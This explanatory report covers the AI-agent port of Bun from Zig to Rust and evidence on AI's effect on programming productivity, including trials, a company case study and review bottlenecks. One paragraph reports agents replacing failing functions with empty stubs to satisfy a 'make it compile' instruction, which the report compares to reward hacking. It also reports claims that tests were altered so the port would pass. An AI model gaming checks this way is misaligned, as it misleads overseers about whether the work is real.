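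One reviewer found a serious bug in code that the compiler had accepted. The code gave a block of memory to a library that would close it a moment later, but Rust would free the block first. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. To find this by reading the code, the reviewer had to work out the order of events during a run, much as a model does in output prediction. Sumner picked the example, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers missed such bugs.

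None of the first translation worked. The agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's commands working one by one, and then started fixing the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after all the tests had passed on every platform.

He mostly watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when they kept making the same mistake. At the start, agents working in the same copy of the project undid each other's changes, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he told them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. This resembles reward hacking, since it satisfied the instruction without producing a working program. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and within hours the agents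 stopped producing them.

At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original code. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't seem to include the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

### After the merge

Sumner reports 19 known regressions (faults the old version did not have) and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert(...)` always runs the code in its brackets, while Rust's `debug_assert!(...)` runs it only in the builds developers use for testing. In one place, that code added a file to a list, so the new program skipped this step in the version for users. Models made a similar mistake when Thimmaiah and colleagues changed what operators meant, though a human translator could easily have made the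 `assert` mistake too.

Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port, but critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say that some were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, because an altered test is neither skipped nor deleted. Finding out how much the changes matter would require comparing the tests before and after the port.

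The best evidence that the port works comes from its use. Anthropic has shipped it inside its coding assistant, Claude Code, since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this from outside the company by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. With the old version, Prisma, which runs customers' programs on its servers, had memory leaks and database connections that did not recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version for the same failures, found none, and put it into production.

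The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, which Piirainen wrote shortly before the release, lists missed release dates going back to 7 July. The team was also adding features and fixing older faults, so the port can't account for all of the delay. But agents were proposing changes faster than anyone merged or closed them. Lockwood found 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in all, according to Piirainen.

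Piirainen also doubts that the port delivered the promised safety, because the new code contains many blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler checks less. About 4% of the code is in these blocks. Sumner had already written in July that most of them were single lines, such as calls to libraries in other languages, and that he expected the share to fall. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, blames the quality of Bun's code. He created Zig, so he also has an interest in this dispute. Nobody spent the same amount of AI labour improving the Zig version, so we can't tell whether that would have worked as well as changing languages.

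According to Bun (2026), version 1.4 fixes more than 2,900 issues and cuts memory use by up to 35%. These figures cover all the work since version 1.3, including a new way of allocating memory, so they don't isolate the effect of Rust. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the 10 October release fixes another 166 issues and adds a TypeScript checker that passes all of the language's conformance tests. The checker is also a port, so its developers again had a working program to copy and a test suite to pass.

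### What the companies' percentages count

Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Nobody outside the companies has checked either figure.

Both measures count code, not working time. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, as before, while an agent adds 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80% of the code, but it hasn't replaced any of the programmer's work. Or the programmer might spend the morning explaining a change to an agent and the afternoon checking the result. The agent gets credit for every line, although the change took the programmer a full day.

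Anthropic has also tried to measure work more directly. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models of who is leading. It covers research as well as programming and refers to August, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 80%. Still, by Anthropic's account, Claude's share of the code is far larger than the share of research and development it leads.

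OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By OpenAI's own figures, people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. METR gives models no such help when it measures their time horizons, so similar systems can have long time horizons and still often need intervention.

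### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial avoids many of these problems. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

That was good evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about current tools. The developers also knew their code so well that an assistant was less useful to them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials on isolated tasks found speed-ups of 21% to 56%.

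METR began a follow-up with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. The estimates suggested a speed-up, but their ranges included the possibility of no effect. By then, some developers would not take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up from the trial, it will show no saving. As more programmers depend on AI, it becomes harder to find a fair comparison group.

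### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues instead followed one business software company over 28 months. The company paid for as much use of AI tools as its developers wanted, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, and of when each developer used the tools. Their main analysis covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

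Early in 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the increase, because other things at the company may have changed in that time.

To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. For example, if a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the colleagues go from 20 to 24, the new user's output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the method attributes a 25% increase to AI.

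| What the estimate compares | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09 |
| The same developers with and without AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month | 1.46 |

He and colleagues' main estimate, 1.46, combines a rise of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a larger gain that builds up with use. The larger gain is less certain because busy developers use the tools more, so high output could be causing heavy use. Two other methods compared new users only with colleagues who had not yet started, and estimated average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. These methods may underestimate a gain that grows over time, but their results show how much the estimate depends on the comparison used.

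Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They worked only about one more day a month. Pull requests that fixed faults grew faster in number than the total, which could mean that developers were clearing old faults or that the new code had created more.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and no limit on spending. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

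### Why output grows less than code

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found an even wider gap between code and finished software in a study published in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A summary from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that downloads did not increase to match.

For example, suppose a new feature takes ten hours of work and AI makes the coding ten times faster.

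| Stage | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to build | 2 | 2 |
| Write the code | 4 | 0.4 |
| Review it | 2 | 2 |
| Integrate, test and release it | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 |

The team now finishes features 10 / 6.4, or about 1.56, times as fast. In general, if a stage takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

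This is known as Amdahl's law. Even if writing the code took no time, the feature would still take six hours, and the speed-up would be 1.67 times. If the AI's code took an extra hour to review, the speed-up would fall from 1.56 to 1.35 times. To work ten times as fast, the team would have to automate at least 90% of the original hours, including most of the deciding, reviewing and releasing.

The gap can be even larger when different people do each stage. For example, a team might write 10 changes a week and have enough reviewers for 13. If AI raises the number written to 28, the team can release only 13, and 15 join the queue every week. Writing has then risen by 180% and releases by 30%, the same as the figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang. A shortage of reviewers would be enough to produce their results, though they could have other causes.

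Review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but not enough to keep pace, and the company made up most of the shortfall with automated review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

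The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is some evidence that quality did not fall sharply, but the measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that is hard to extend. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass automatic tests, which is a reason to be cautious about removing human reviewers.

Open-source projects are under a similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people write with AI are closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that programmers worry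 about the growing gap between the effort of producing contributions and the effort of reviewing them.

Even when coding is faster, somebody still has to find out what customers need and describe it precisely enough for an agent to act on. Changes also have to fit with the rest of a system, which may help explain the smaller gains in the company's older projects, although those also used older technology. Extra software is worth little if nobody wants it, and demand may be part of why downloads lagged behind in the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang.

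Bun's port avoided most of these limits. It started from a finished version of the product, which most software projects don't have, so what to build was already settled. Tests checked the result automatically, and other agents did most of the reviewing. Writing and correcting code made up nearly all the remaining work until the merge, so doing it faster greatly sped up the port.

### Automated tasks and automated jobs

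By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company in the study were labeled as AI-written. The developers produced about twice as much as before in slightly more working days, so each pull request still took roughly half as much of their time as it used to. If AI had taken over 90% of their work, they could have produced ten times as much in the same hours. AI had automated most of the code writing, which is one task in a programmer's job.

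In the ten-hour example, coding falls from 40% of the team's time to about 6%. The team spends the rest on tasks it already did. Whether the company needs fewer programmers depends on how much more software it wants. Each feature takes 64% of the former hours, so total hours fall if the company builds less than about 56% more features and rise if it builds more.

So far, the company hasn't met its target by using fewer people. Total pull requests grew about 1.5 times as fast as pull requests per developer, which implies that about 1.5 times as many people were submitting them. Some may have been managers, whose output rose by about 86% when they started using AI, the largest increase of any group. We can't predict employment in general from one company, particularly one that could spend heavily on both staff and tools.

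Bun has gone further in automating the writing of code. In the month before Piirainen wrote his criticism, the project's bot made about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes), and Sumner made 790. Agents now also open many of the pull requests. But people at Bun still decide when to release a version, and Sumner says people review agents' proposed fixes for bugs found by automated testing. To show that agents had automated the whole job, a project would have to run for months with agents choosing the work, approving it, releasing it and handling users' complaints, while the software remained good enough to depend on.
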